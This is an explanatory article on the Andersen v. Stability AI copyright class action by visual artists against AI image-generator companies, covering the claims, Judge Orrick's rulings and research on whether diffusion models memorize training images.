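# Andersen v. Stability AI: the visual artists' copyright class action against AI image generators

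## The artists, the companies and what the lawsuit claims

*Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd.* is a copyright lawsuit by visual artists against four companies whose software makes pictures from written descriptions. Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed it on 13 January 2023 in the federal trial court for the Northern District of California, and Judge William H. Orrick presides. The defendants are Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and, since November 2023, Runway AI. No court has ruled on the merits, and Orrick will not hear argument on the evidence before September 2027. According to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026), the artists are now pursuing copyright claims against all four companies and claims under the Lanham Act (the federal trademark law) against Midjourney alone.

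The artists want to sue as a class, meaning on behalf of everyone in their position. In 2023 they defined the class as, roughly, every person or business in the United States that held a copyright in a work used to train one of the defendants' image products. They estimated then that it had "at least thousands" of members, and in January 2026 they put the number in the millions. Orrick has not decided whether to allow the class, so this is still a proposed class action.

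### The artists

Judge Orrick described the three original plaintiffs in his October 2023 order in *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd.*, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Andersen is a full-time cartoonist and illustrator in Oregon who claims copyright in more than two hundred works in the training data. McKernan, a full-time artist in Tennessee, claims more than thirty works, and Ortiz, a full-time artist in California, claims at least twelve.

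The *First Amended Complaint* (2023) added seven plaintiffs: Hawke Southworth of Oregon, Grzegorz Rutkowski of Poland, Gregory Manchess of Kentucky, Gerald Brom of Georgia, Jingna Zhang of Washington state, Julia Kaye of California and Adam Ellis of New York. The original three had not asked the court's permission to add anyone, but the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motions to Dismiss* (2024) let the additions stand because Orrick would have given permission if asked. The two sides' *Joint Case Management Statement* (2026), filed in January 2026, lists eight plaintiffs, without McKernan and Southworth. The Joseph Saveri Law Firm in San Francisco and Matthew Butterick, a lawyer in Los Angeles, represent the artists.

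### The companies

This is the artists' account of what each company did. Emad Mostaque, a former hedge-fund manager, founded Stability AI in London in 2020. In August 2022 the company released Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone could download for free, and it sold access to the same technology through a website called DreamStudio. Much of the underlying research came from a group at Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich. Robin Rombach, one of the group's main developers, joined Stability, and another, Patrick Esser, joined Runway, a New York company founded in 2018. The artists allege that the two firms collaborated on Stable Diffusion and that each downloaded billions of images to train versions of it. Their claims against Runway concern version 1.5, and their claims against Stability concern versions including 2.0 and XL 1.0. Both companies gave their versions away and also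 built them into their own products.

David Holz founded Midjourney in San Francisco in 2021. The company sells subscriptions to an image generator that customers use through an app or the chat service Discord. The artists accuse Midjourney of training its own models on their work and of using Stable Diffusion, which it put into a test version of its product in August 2022.

DeviantArt has run an online community for artists since 2000, and McKernan, Southworth, Rutkowski and Zhang all had accounts there. In November 2022 it launched DreamUp, a generator for paying customers that runs on Stable Diffusion 1.4. In 2023 the artists accused it of copying a finished model into its product but, unlike the other defendants, not of training one. The copyright claim against DeviantArt therefore depends on the contention that the model itself contains their art. The artists also complained that many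 of the images used to train that model came from DeviantArt's own pages, where members had posted them.

### From an artist's web page to a training set

Ortiz's website has a page for a 2012 graphite drawing, "Serf and Greyhounds". Its path from there into a training set starts with LAION, a Hamburg non-profit that compiles free datasets for AI developers.

LAION extracted the web addresses of captioned images from the code of pages in Common Crawl, an archive of some 250 billion web pages. It then downloaded the images and ran each one, with its caption, through a model called CLIP, which turns pictures and text into lists of numbers. If the two lists are close together, the caption probably describes the picture. LAION removed the poor matches and published the rest as a table, in which each row has an image's web address, caption, dimensions and matching score. The first table, LAION-400M,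 came out in August 2021 with 400 million rows. LAION-5B has 5.85 billion rows, which also include an estimate of how likely the image is to have a watermark.

Neither table contains any pictures. A developer who wants to train on LAION-5B has to download them, usually with a free program called img2dataset, which goes through the list of addresses and saves a copy of whatever it finds at each one. The artists emphasize this because, if the dataset holds only addresses, every company that trained on it must have made its own copies and can't say that LAION did all the copying.

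Material that the companies have since handed over supports the artists here. By January 2026 Runway had given them more than 60 terabytes of LAION-5B data on hard drives. That averages about ten kilobytes for each of the dataset's 5.85 billion rows, far more than a web address and a caption need, so the drives very probably hold image files. Stability had turned over about 100 terabytes of training data. DeviantArt reported that it had no relevant LAION data, which fits the accusation that it took the model ready-made.

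Showing that a particular picture was in the set is harder. The artists looked up their names on two websites that search the LAION tables by CLIP similarity, a method that is neither exact nor complete. The companies objected that the results for Andersen included many hundreds of works with no artist's name attached. Ortiz's drawing is better evidence because the search returned it with the exact caption from her site and an address that led back there.

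The funding of LAION is also disputed. Mostaque wrote in August 2022 that he had funded it, and after the artists sued, he wrote that Stability had not.

### How a diffusion model works

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: training teaches it to remove noise from images. In the standard recipe, the developer takes a training image *x* and mixes it with random noise *n* in some proportion, giving

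√a · *x* + √(1 − a) · *n*

where *a* is a number between 0 and 1. With *a* near 1 the picture is almost clean, and with *a* near 0 it is television static. The model receives this mixture, the value of *a* and a numerical version of the caption, and has to estimate the noise. The developer's software measures how far off the estimate is and nudges the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that the error would be slightly smaller next time. Then it does the same with another image, and so on through billions of examples. (Stable Diffusion works on a smaller numerical encoding of each picture instead of the pixels themselves, but the principle is the same.)

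To make a new picture, the software starts with pure noise and has the model remove a little at a time. The user's prompt takes the place of the caption and guides each step. If many captions in the training data contained "Grzegorz Rutkowski", typing that name makes the picture look more like his work. The artists point out that names are especially effective in prompts and that users know this.

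The description so far is fairly uncontroversial, but the artists also allege that the model stores the steps needed to rebuild each training image, so that the weights amount to a compressed copy of the collection. Training has no explicit step for storing images. But a model can reduce its error on an image by fitting it very closely, so finding out how much of any one image ends up in the weights takes experiments.

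### The law, and what a judge can decide early on

US copyright law gives the owner of a work the exclusive right to copy it, to distribute copies and to make derivative works, which recast, transform or adapt the original. The artists argue that the companies infringed by downloading and copying the images for training (the training theory), that the trained model is itself an infringing copy or derivative work (the model theory), and that a company distributes their art when it distributes the model (the distribution theory). They also accuse Stability and Runway of induced infringement, which means intentionally encouraging or causing others to infringe.

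Artists own the copyright in a work as soon as they make it, but they must register a US work with the Copyright Office before suing over it. McKernan and Ortiz had registered nothing when the case began, so their first copyright claims failed, and Andersen could sue only over the sixteen collections she had registered. Ortiz later registered some works and used them in a claim against Runway, the only one of the companies that was not yet a defendant when she registered them.

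Fair use is the main defence in cases like this one. It permits some copying without a licence. Courts judge it by four factors: the purpose and character of the use, the nature of the work, how much the defendant took, and the effect on the market for the work. Williams's *AI Litigation Tracker* describes how music publishers argued all four against the AI company Anthropic. They contended that lyrics are useful as training data only for producing more lyrics, that lyrics are highly expressive, that Anthropic copied them whole, and that the copying hurt both lyrics websites and a potential market for training licences. The same factors apply in image cases, though the facts differ.

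Orrick has considered none of this so far, because he has ruled only on motions to dismiss. On such a motion, the judge takes the plausible facts in the complaint as true, draws reasonable inferences in the plaintiff's favour, and asks whether the law would then give the plaintiff a remedy. He may reject bare conclusions, but he may not weigh evidence or decide how the software works. Stability disputed the artists' account of the copying but accepted that he could not settle the dispute at that stage. If a claim fails, he normally lets the plaintiff plead it again with more facts. Ball, Lalla and colleagues, in *Artist's Copyright Claim against Stability AI Moves Forward*, credit Orrick with the first federal ruling on a motion to dismiss a generative AI copyright suit, but the claims that survived have only been found plausible as pleaded.

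Discovery follows, in which each side must hand over documents and answer questions. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a ruling on the evidence without a trial, which the judge can grant only if no material fact is in real dispute. Any remaining claims go to a jury.

### The grievance and the answer

The artists complain that the companies took their work without consent, credit or pay, and now sell a substitute for it. They call the products "copyright-laundering devices". Someone who might have commissioned a picture or bought a print can instead type the artist's name and get an image in that artist's style. McKernan reported that the top internet search result for their name had become a Midjourney image made with that name in the prompt. At a Senate hearing in July 2023, where Ortiz also testified, Senator Mazie Hirono asked Ben Brooks of Stability whether the company paid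 for its training data. Brooks replied, "There is no arrangement in place." The artists want damages, the destruction of the copies and a court order to stop the conduct.

Imitation of their style is probably what most upsets working artists, but copyright protects particular works, not a manner of drawing. The artists also conceded in their first complaint that a generated picture is generally unlikely to match any specific training image closely. That helps explain why their main claim is about the copying that goes into training. It also explains why Andersen, Ortiz, Rutkowski, Brom and Kaye accuse Midjourney under the Lanham Act of trading on their names and the distinctive look of their work.

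The companies answer, in general terms, that a model learns patterns from an enormous number of images and does not store the pictures. Stability adds that Stable Diffusion has many lawful uses, such as making art from prompts that mention no artist. If the companies are right about storage, the model and distribution theories are much weaker. The training theory is largely unaffected, because a developer has to copy the images before the model can learn from them. The companies need fair use or some other defence against that theory.

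### The complaints so far

The artists have rewritten their complaint three times. The Fashion Law's *Andersen, et al., v. Stability AI Ltd., et al* gives the dates of the first three versions. Midpage's *Andersen v. Stability AI Ltd* (2025) notes that the artists based the copyright claims in their second amended complaint solely on the LAION datasets. In June 2025 Magistrate Judge Cisneros, who handles the discovery disputes, refused to make Midjourney hand over its other training datasets because the copyright claims did not concern those datasets.

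The artists then asked to expand their complaint with evidence from discovery of further copying by Midjourney and DeviantArt. Orrick agreed, and MLex's *Artists add proposed classes to US copyright lawsuit against Runway AI, others* (2026) confirms that the artists filed a third amended complaint. The public copy is partly redacted. Lawyers at McKool Smith, which tracks AI lawsuits, read the additions as concerning DreamUp's training data and Midjourney's use of DataComp, another large public collection of captioned images.

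| Date | Pleading | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2023 | Complaint | Three artists sue Stability AI, Midjourney and DeviantArt |
| 29 November 2023 | First amended complaint | Seven more artists join; Runway AI becomes a defendant |
| 31 October 2024 | Second amended complaint | Copyright claims rest on the LAION datasets alone |
| 27 February 2026 | Third amended complaint | More proposed classes, datasets and products |

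## What Judge Orrick dismissed and what he let proceed

Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on the companies' motions to dismiss the first two complaints. On 30 October 2023, he found the original complaint "defective in numerous respects" and kept only Andersen's claim that Stability had directly infringed her copyright (700 F. Supp. 3d 853). He also left standing a request for a declaration that the companies had broken the law, but that adds little without an underlying claim. He gave the artists thirty days to amend the claims he had dismissed. On 12 August 2024, he let all the copyright claims in the amended complaint proceed, along with two Lanham Act claims against Midjourney (744 F. Supp. 3d 956).

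### The training theory

Andersen alleged that Stability had acquired billions of copyrighted images without permission and trained Stable Diffusion on them. Stability denied this but did not argue that the allegations, if true, fell short of infringement, so Orrick had little to decide on this claim. In 2024 neither Stability nor Runway challenged the training claims against them. The artists' main claim has therefore proceeded without the parties seriously arguing whether training infringes copyright.

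The companies disputed who could sue and over which works, and the artists did not contest the limits that registration put on them. At a hearing in July 2023, the artists' lawyers said they were not asserting copyright claims for McKernan and Ortiz, and Orrick dismissed those claims with prejudice. The amended complaint added five artists who had registered work before the case began: Zhang, Brom, Manchess, Kaye and Ellis. Ortiz also returned with her individual claim against Runway, which Runway did not ask Orrick to dismiss.

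The companies also wanted Andersen to say exactly which drawings in her sixteen registered collections Stability had copied. She had searched her name on haveibeentrained.com, a site that searches the LAION tables, and she attested that the results included some of her registered works. Orrick accepted this in the 2023 order, reasoning that if LAION had scraped five billion images, it had plausibly picked up every registered work of hers that was online. He did not follow earlier cases in which judges had demanded more detail, because one concerned a catalogue of miniature furniture and another just three books. His inference was generous, since LAION discarded images that matched their captions poorly, but the companies could test it in discovery.

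In 2023, Orrick dismissed the claims that DeviantArt and Midjourney had infringed copyright through training. The artists themselves alleged that LAION had scraped the images at Stability's direction and that Stability had done the training. DeviantArt's website was a major source of the images, but a company does not infringe copyright just because someone else copies from its site. The training claim against Midjourney rested on little more than a remark by its chief executive, David Holz, that the training data was "just a big scrape of the internet" and that the company used published datasets. Orrick could not tell whether the artists were accusing Midjourney of training on their images, of using Stable Diffusion, or of both, and he told them to clarify.

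The amended complaint accused Midjourney of both training its own models on LAION datasets (early ones, including version 1, on LAION-400M and later ones, including version 5.2, on LAION-5B) and building Stable Diffusion into its product. Midjourney replied that each artist had to name the registered works it had used. Orrick disagreed, for much the same reason as in Andersen's case, and added that the artists disputed how open to inspection this "open source" software was. The artists had also attached pictures that Midjourney produced when given their names as prompts. Midjourney objected that the pictures might derive from unregistered works or borrow only elements that copyright does not protect. That could well be right, but the artists offered the pictures to make their account plausible and did not yet have to prove infringement.

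Midjourney then challenged the artists' copyright registrations. Some of Andersen's and Kaye's registrations covered compilations, and Midjourney argued that copyright in a compilation extends only to its new material. It also argued that two of Brom's three registrations covered text, not artwork. Orrick found it enough for now that each of these artists had at least one registration that was valid on its face. The objection could still narrow the case later, because everyone agrees that an artist cannot sue over a picture if the registration covers only the words.

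In their first complaint, the artists accused all three original defendants of vicarious copyright infringement, under which a company is liable for other people's infringement if it can supervise them and profits directly from the infringement. The alleged infringers were "imposters" who used the generators to make fakes, but the artists did not allege that anyone had faked Andersen's work. In the amended complaint, they dropped this claim and accused Stability and Runway of induced infringement instead. Orrick let the new claim proceed, along with the model and distribution theories.

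### Signatures, watermarks and captions

The artists also sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, a 1998 federal law that protects copyright management information (CMI), meaning signatures, watermarks, captions and other data that identify a work or its owner. Section 1202(b) forbids anyone to intentionally remove CMI without permission if they know, or have reasonable grounds to know, that doing so will help someone infringe or hide an infringement. All ten artists joined this claim, including those with no registered work to sue over.

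In 2023 Orrick called the allegations about copyright management information (CMI) "wholly conclusory". The artists had mentioned names and signatures in general terms, and he told each of them to identify the CMI on their own works and allege which company removed it and when. The amended complaint added these details. It described training as a process designed to remove or alter CMI, and showed some of the artists' marked images beside pictures Midjourney had generated from their names.

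By then Stability had a new argument, from the Northern District of California's *Doe 1 v. GitHub, Inc.* (2024). Programmers had sued over Copilot, an AI tool that writes code, alleging that it sometimes reproduced their code verbatim but more often in modified form. Judge Jon Tigar held that section 1202(b) covers only identical copies. On his reading, someone who makes a different work and leaves the author's name off it has not removed anything. A federal court in Texas had read the law the other way, and Orrick acknowledged that the point was unsettled, but he sided with Tigar. The artists had not alleged that Stable Diffusion produced an identical copy of any of their works, so he dismissed the claims against Stability, Runway and Midjourney with prejudice.

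The artists had cited researchers who got Stable Diffusion to reproduce some of its training images. Orrick thought this made the copyright claims more plausible, but it did not help here because the artists had not alleged that the model could reproduce their own pictures. His reasoning is a little odd. The artists alleged that the removal happened during training, when the companies were handling copies of their actual images, but he rejected the claim because the output contained no identical picture.

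The programmers appealed while the rest of their case was still pending. The law firm Venable (2024) described the question for the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Orrick, as whether section 1202(b) requires identical copies. The programmers lost on 16 September 2026. In *Doe v. GitHub, Inc*, Miller (2026) wrote for a three-judge panel that Copilot creates new works that never contained CMI, rather than removing it from a copy of an existing work. The programmers had given examples of "essentially verbatim" output, so this reasoning seems to go further than Orrick's. Under it, the artists' claim might have failed even if they had shown a near-perfect copy of one of Ortiz's drawings without her signature.

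Mullin (2026), in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, welcomed the decision on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group that had filed a brief in the case. The artists' lawyers, Matthew Butterick and the Saveri firm, were on the losing side. But the panel declined to consider the programmers' "input" theory, which concerns what goes into a model rather than what comes out, because they had forfeited it. That theory is closer to what the artists pleaded. The artists' CMI claims are finished in Orrick's court, but they could try the theory on appeal after a final judgment.

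Orrick also dismissed with prejudice the claim that Stability supplied *false* CMI, which section 1202(a) forbids. Stability distributes its models with a standard licence that asserts copyright in them. The artists argued that this assertion was false because the models infringe the artists' copyrights. Orrick answered that the licence claims rights in Stable Diffusion, not in the pictures used to train it, and that no reader would plausibly take it to claim the artists' work.

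### The artists' names and the look of their work

California's right of publicity lets people sue a business that uses their name for its own advantage. In their first complaint, the artists invoked this right against all three companies, objecting that users could ask for pictures "in the style" of a named artist. In their briefs, they argued instead that the companies had misused their names, and at the hearing they narrowed this to the use of their names in advertising.

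Orrick dismissed the publicity claims with leave to amend. He found no facts in the complaint showing that any company had used Andersen's, McKernan's or Ortiz's name in advertising. He also found that the artists had not explained how a picture generated from their names could pass for their work, when they had conceded that generated pictures were unlikely to match a training image closely. DeviantArt had also raised a free-speech defence, under which California protects a work that adds enough creative material to a person's likeness, but Orrick postponed ruling on it until there was evidence.

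The artists did not plead these claims again. Five of them instead sued Midjourney under the Lanham Act, with more factual support. Holz had posted a link on Discord to a spreadsheet of some 4,700 artists, including all five. He called it "our style list" and promoted it as a guide to the styles Midjourney could produce. The artists also alleged that Midjourney's online "showcase" displayed users' pictures with the artists' names.

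Their first Lanham Act claim, false endorsement, requires that customers are likely to be misled into thinking the artists sponsor or approve of the product. Midjourney argued that the list was not false, since the artists did not deny that its software recognized the names. It added that Holz had told Discord users the names came from "wikipedia and magic the gathering" (the latter is a fantasy card game). Orrick refused to weigh the rest of the Discord conversation on a motion to dismiss because the artists disputed its meaning, and he noted that they also relied on the showcase.

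Midjourney also invoked the First Amendment, which protects the use of a name in an expressive work if the name has some artistic relevance and does not explicitly mislead people about the source. Orrick was not sure that promoting an image generator counts as expression, even if customers use it to make art. The artists still have to show, and will probably find it hard to show, that a reasonably careful customer would read a list of 4,700 names as endorsements.

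The second claim concerns trade dress, the distinctive look of a product. Each artist described their own. Kaye's consists of three-panel black-and-white comics drawn in a thin line of constant width, each showing a small moment from the artist's life. Rutkowski's is "lavish fantasy scenes rendered in a classical painting style". The artists alleged that CLIP, the model that relates pictures to text, works inside Midjourney as a "trade dress database", from which a user can call up an artist's look by typing the artist's name. Because users make the pictures, the artists also had to allege that Midjourney had some control over the infringement. They alleged that it had this control because it built CLIP into its generator and promoted artists' names as prompts.

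Midjourney called the descriptions too broad and said the artists wanted a monopoly on common ways of drawing. It also argued that the features were functional, and trademark law does not protect functional features. Orrick agreed that some of the descriptions were vague by themselves and that nobody can own "simple, cartoony drawings" or "gritty fantasy paintings". But he held that he had to consider all the elements together, along with CLIP and the use of the artists' names. On functionality, he said Midjourney had relied on cases about things like jewellery and keychains and ignored the Ninth Circuit's test.

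A more basic objection was that trademark law does not protect an artist's style at all. Midjourney could cite the leading treatise, *McCarthy on Trademarks and Unfair Competition*, according to which courts "have almost uniformly said no" to such protection. In one case, a photographer failed to establish a trademark in a photograph because, even if it showed a unique artistic style, it identified the artist and not any goods or services the artist sold. In the 2024 order, Orrick acknowledged these authorities but thought they did "not readily fit" a product that allegedly works as a database of artists' looks, sold by a company that names those artists in its promotion. He left the argument to be decided on "a full record".

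The claim therefore depends largely on whether "database" is a fair description of CLIP, which can associate a name with visual features without storing a separate record for each artist. If the evidence shows only that kind of association, Midjourney will have a good argument that the artists are claiming to own a style after all.

### DeviantArt's terms and unjust enrichment

McKernan and others with DeviantArt accounts sued the company for breach of contract. Their first complaint cited its terms of service and privacy statement without identifying the provisions they claimed bound it. They settled on section 16 only in their brief. That section gives DeviantArt a licence to copy members' work and make derivative works from it "for the sole purpose" of making it available through the service. The artists argued that DeviantArt exceeded that purpose when it adopted Stable Diffusion, knowing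 that Stability had scraped members' art from the site.

Orrick twice rejected the claim that DeviantArt had breached its terms of service. DeviantArt had no part in the scraping or the training, and nothing in its terms prevented it from using someone else's model, even one it knew had been trained partly on its members' pictures. Section 16 also warned members that third parties would be able to copy what they posted. In 2023 he saw no facts suggesting that Stability was bound by the terms or that members could enforce them against it.

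The amended complaint added a claim under the implied covenant of good faith, which bars a party from frustrating what a contract promises. The artists said DreamUp had "unleashed a flood of AI-generated images" on the site and put DeviantArt in competition with its own members. This probably angered DeviantArt's members most, but the artists could not point to any contract term that promised them protection from competition or scraping. Orrick had announced before the 2024 hearing that he meant to dismiss the contract claims. At the hearing, the artists' lawyers did not contest this or suggest further facts, and he dismissed the claims with prejudice.

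In the amended complaint, the artists added a claim for unjust enrichment to recover what all four companies had gained from their work. Orrick dismissed it, with one last chance to amend, on the ground of preemption. Under that rule, federal copyright law displaces state-law claims that protect the same rights, unless they have an extra element that makes them a different kind of claim. The same rule had defeated part of an unfair competition claim in 2023. In their briefs, the artists said the real wrong was the companies' trade on their reputations and "artistic personas", but Orrick pointed out that the complaint was about the use of their works.

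These rulings left McKernan and Southworth with very little, because neither had a copyright or Lanham Act claim of their own and Orrick had now dismissed their other claims. That is probably why the January 2026 list of plaintiffs does not include them.

| Claim | Defendant | October 2023 | August 2024 | Now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training theory | Stability | Proceeded, for Andersen only | Not challenged | Pending |
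| Training theory | Midjourney | Dismissed with leave to amend | Proceeded | Pending |
| Training theory | Runway | Not yet a defendant | Not challenged | Pending |
| Model and distribution theories | Midjourney | Dismissed with leave to amend | Proceeded | Pending |
| Model and distribution theories | Runway | Not yet a defendant | Proceeded | Pending |
| Copying the finished model into DreamUp | DeviantArt | Dismissed with leave to amend | Proceeded | Pending |
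| Vicarious copyright infringement | Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt | Dismissed with leave to amend | Not pleaded again | Dropped |
| Induced infringement | Stability, Runway | Not yet pleaded | Proceeded | Pending |
| CMI | Stability, Midjourney | Dismissed with leave to amend | Dismissed with prejudice | Over, unless revived on appeal |
| CMI | Runway | Not yet a defendant | Dismissed with prejudice | Over, unless revived on appeal |
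| CMI | DeviantArt | Dismissed with leave to amend | Not pleaded again | Dropped |
| Right of publicity | Stability, Midjourney, DeviantArt | Dismissed with leave to amend | Not pleaded again | Dropped |
| False endorsement and trade dress | Midjourney | Not yet pleaded | Proceeded | Pending |
| Breach of contract | DeviantArt | Dismissed with leave to amend | Dismissed with prejudice | Over, unless revived on appeal |
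| Unjust enrichment | All four | Not yet pleaded | Dismissed with leave to amend | Dismissed, unless pleaded again |

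## Whether the trained model contains copies of the artists' images

The training theory concerns what the companies did with the artists' pictures before the model existed, while the model and distribution theories concern the resulting file. If that file is a copy of the pictures, anyone who copies or distributes it needs permission or a defence, even if they had no part in the training. DeviantArt is the clearest example, since in 2023 the artists accused it only of building a finished model into DreamUp. It objected that the same reasoning would make infringers of the millions of people who have downloaded such models, which is true unless fair use or another defence protects them.

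The Copyright Act defines a copy broadly, as any material object that holds a work in a stable form from which people can perceive or reproduce it, with or without a machine. So the model's weights can be a copy of Ortiz's drawing as long as a computer can reproduce the drawing from them, even if nobody can see it by looking at the weights.

### What each side believes is in the file

In their first complaint, the artists wrote that a trained diffusion model can produce a copy of any of its training images. They compared the model to a computer directory of billions of JPEG files, but with better compression. Emad Mostaque, then Stability's chief executive, had similarly said that the company took 100,000 gigabytes of images and compressed them into a two-gigabyte file that "can recreate any of those". The 100,000-gigabyte figure roughly matches the amount of training data Stability has since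 turned over. A jury might well give weight to a chief executive's description of his own product, but he was also promoting it, and his claim that the file can recreate any of the images is almost certainly wrong.

In the amended complaint, the artists added research on models reproducing training images, along with pictures that Runway's and Midjourney's products had made when prompted with the artists' names. The pictures are weaker evidence of stored copies than they look. A picture in Rutkowski's manner suggests that the model learned something from his paintings, but a model that had learned only what his fantasy scenes tend to look like could make the same picture without containing a copy of any of them. The artists also showed what Runway's product made when given images as prompts, but any resemblance there could come from the image the user supplied.

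The companies answered that five billion images could not fit into a working program. They said the artists' own account of diffusion described mathematics that captures concepts from pictures rather than copying the pictures. They also relied heavily on the artists' admission that an output is generally unlikely to match any training image closely, which the artists explained by saying that the model blends many images into a hybrid. A model could be able to copy every picture and still rarely do it, but the artists' admission is hard to reconcile with their comparison of the model to a directory of JPEGs.

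### The arithmetic

Mostaque's figures imply a compression ratio of 50,000 to 1. An ordinary JPEG shrinks a photograph by something like 10 to 1 before the damage becomes obvious. Spread over five billion images, the file has room for

2,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 5,000,000,000 images = 0.4 bytes per image.

That is about three bits, enough to pick out one of nine possibilities. The user's caption narrows down which picture to make, but it leaves far more than nine candidates.

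Stable Diffusion 1.4, the version that researchers have studied most closely, was trained on far fewer than five billion images. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (Nasr, Hayes and colleagues, 2023) gives a figure of 160 million. The parties call this the Carlini paper, after Nicholas Carlini, another of its lead authors. At 160 million images, the model has 12.5 bytes per image, about enough for a dozen letters of plain text and still far too little to store every picture.

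These are averages, though, and a model could use far more of its capacity on some pictures than on others. By Mostaque's figures, the original images took up about 20 kilobytes each. A hundred of them would fill two megabytes, a thousandth of the file. A file containing only such images would hold 100,000 of them, or one in every 50,000 images in the training set. These figures therefore rule out the directory of JPEGs the artists described, but are consistent with a model that stores a few pictures quite well.

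### What researchers have extracted

Nasr and colleagues looked for such pictures in Stable Diffusion 1.4. They expected repetition to make memorization more likely, so they took the captions of the 350,000 images with the most near-duplicates in the training set. They generated 500 pictures from each caption, starting from different random noise each time, for a total of 175 million. Normally the 500 pictures would all differ. If at least ten were nearly identical, the researchers suspected memorization and checked those pictures against the training images.

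The researchers found 94 matches by measuring pixel differences. After also inspecting the 1,000 most likely candidates by eye, they put the total at 109. (They say the inspection added 13, which would make 107, but DeviantArt and others cite 109.) One match was a portrait of the American evangelist Ann Graham Lotz, which the model reproduced almost unchanged when the researchers typed her name.

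The researchers then tried the pictures least like anything else in the training set and repeated both tests on Imagen, a larger Google model that is not part of this lawsuit.

| Model | Images tried | Near-copies | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 350,000 most duplicated | 109 | 0.03% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 10,000 most unusual | 0 | 0% |
| Imagen | 1,000 most duplicated | 23 | 2.3% |
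| Imagen | 500 most unusual | 3 | 0.6% |

The overall shares are not quite comparable, since the researchers tested Imagen only on the most duplicated images. But Imagen's three unusual pictures each appeared only once in the training set, so a model can memorize a picture that isn't duplicated. Nasr and colleagues attributed the difference to Imagen's greater capacity, longer training and smaller dataset. That could matter for the later and larger models in this case, such as Stable Diffusion XL 1.0.

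DeviantArt says the study shows that memorization is rare even where it is most likely, so Stable Diffusion 1.4 could not plausibly reproduce the plaintiffs' works. The artists inferred from the same study that the model could reproduce protected expression from *every* registered work in their complaint. They dispute the companies' conclusions from the size and choice of the sample.

The numbers support DeviantArt's argument about a typical picture much better than the artists'. Most of the extracted images had at least a hundred near-duplicates, though the search was biased towards such images. Photographs of recognizable people made up 58% of the extracted images, products for sale 17%, logos or posters 14%, and other art and graphics about a tenth.

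Still, 109 is a minimum, because the researchers tested only a small fraction of the training set, used one method, and counted only near-copies of whole images. When they asked for a photograph of Barack Obama, the model produced a recognizable one, but they did not count it because it matched no single training image. Andersen's comics repeatedly feature the same young woman with dark hair, big eyes and a striped shirt. A model might learn to draw her without memorizing any one comic, and US copyright can protect a sufficiently distinctive character. The researchers did not test for that kind of copying.

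In *A Reproducible Extraction of Training Images from Diffusion Models*, Webster (2023) later used far less computing to extract training images from models including Stable Diffusion 2.0 and Midjourney's version 4. This brings the evidence closer to the products the artists are suing over. He also found "template verbatims," in which the model reproduces most of a training image but varies part of it. A simple comparison of whole pictures can miss these, and they appeared even in systems whose developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

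### When a model memorizes

More recent work helps explain why copies are rare. In principle, a diffusion model that minimized its training error would only reproduce its training images. The companies' description of models as learning patterns therefore applies only when training falls short of that minimum. Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) investigated how far short it usually falls in *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*.

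The researchers trained small models on between 128 and 32,768 photographs of celebrities' faces, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels in greyscale. They counted a generated face as memorized if it was more than three times closer to one training image than to any other. The models started making good faces after about 100,000 training steps, regardless of how many photographs they were trained on. Memorization began later, after roughly 300 steps per photograph, or about 300,000 steps with 1,000 photographs and three million with 10,000. Between those two points, the models made new faces without copying the training photographs. Models with more parameters reached both points sooner. Above a certain number of photographs, a model of a given size never memorized them, however long it was trained.

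This supports the companies' position on the typical image, since their training sets were enormous. But the models tested were tiny, with four million parameters in the main experiment against 890 million in Stable Diffusion 1.4, so we can't assume the 300 steps apply to Stable Diffusion. The experiments also varied the number of distinct photographs, so they don't show what happens to one picture that appears hundreds of times in a huge collection. Nasr and colleagues found most of their copies among such repeated pictures. If any plaintiff's work is in the weights, it is more likely to be a comic that people have reposted all over the internet than a drawing that appears only on Ortiz's website.

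Finding out whether the model contains copies would take some effort. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that earlier extraction methods relied on known captions, access to the training set, or sifting through a vast number of outputs, so an ordinary customer will seldom come across a copy by accident. The artists' experts would be better placed, because discovery gives them the captions and the training data. If they do retrieve a copy, the difficulty of retrieving it does not mean the model file never contained it.

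### How Orrick has ruled

Orrick has considered this question only at the pleading stage. In his October 2023 order for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, he told the artists to define "compressed copies" and support the claim with facts. If they meant that Stable Diffusion contains instructions for rebuilding all or part of the images, they had to explain that instead. He was unsure whether DeviantArt or Midjourney could be liable for offering a program that contained only instructions for making pictures with a few elements of a protected image.

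The artists had also argued that every picture the generators produce is a derivative work, because the model makes it entirely out of training images. Orrick found this implausible, since not every training image is under copyright. He also doubted that the theory could survive without substantial similarity, the usual test of whether one work takes enough protected expression from another. Courts in the Ninth Circuit apply it by comparing the works' elements objectively and then considering an ordinary observer's impression. The artists replied that similarity is irrelevant once they prove direct copying, and cited a case about a venue that had played copyrighted songs, but in that case the audience heard the actual songs. Orrick found another case more useful, in which a company had altered a photographer's pictures and combined them into collages, and the originals were still recognizable.

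The judge nearly dismissed the derivative-output theory for good, but held back because the artists had also alleged that outputs could be similar enough to pass for fakes of their work.

In August 2024, Judge Orrick of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the artists had pleaded enough to continue. He held that the model and distribution theories both depend on whether Stable Diffusion contains the artists' protected works "in some manner". At this stage, it did not matter that the model might contain them as algorithmic or mathematical representations. He cited a copyright treatise's point that a film is still a film when it is on videotape. That seems right as law, but a videotape reliably plays back the whole film, and the parties disagree about whether Stable Diffusion does anything comparable with the artists' pictures.

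Runway argued that the artists had to identify outputs substantially similar to their works. Orrick found the usual cases on similarity unhelpful when a product was alleged to have trained on the works and to draw on them in operation. But he wrote that the requirement might still be a hurdle, depending on whether the products can generate similar pictures because of "overtraining" or by design.

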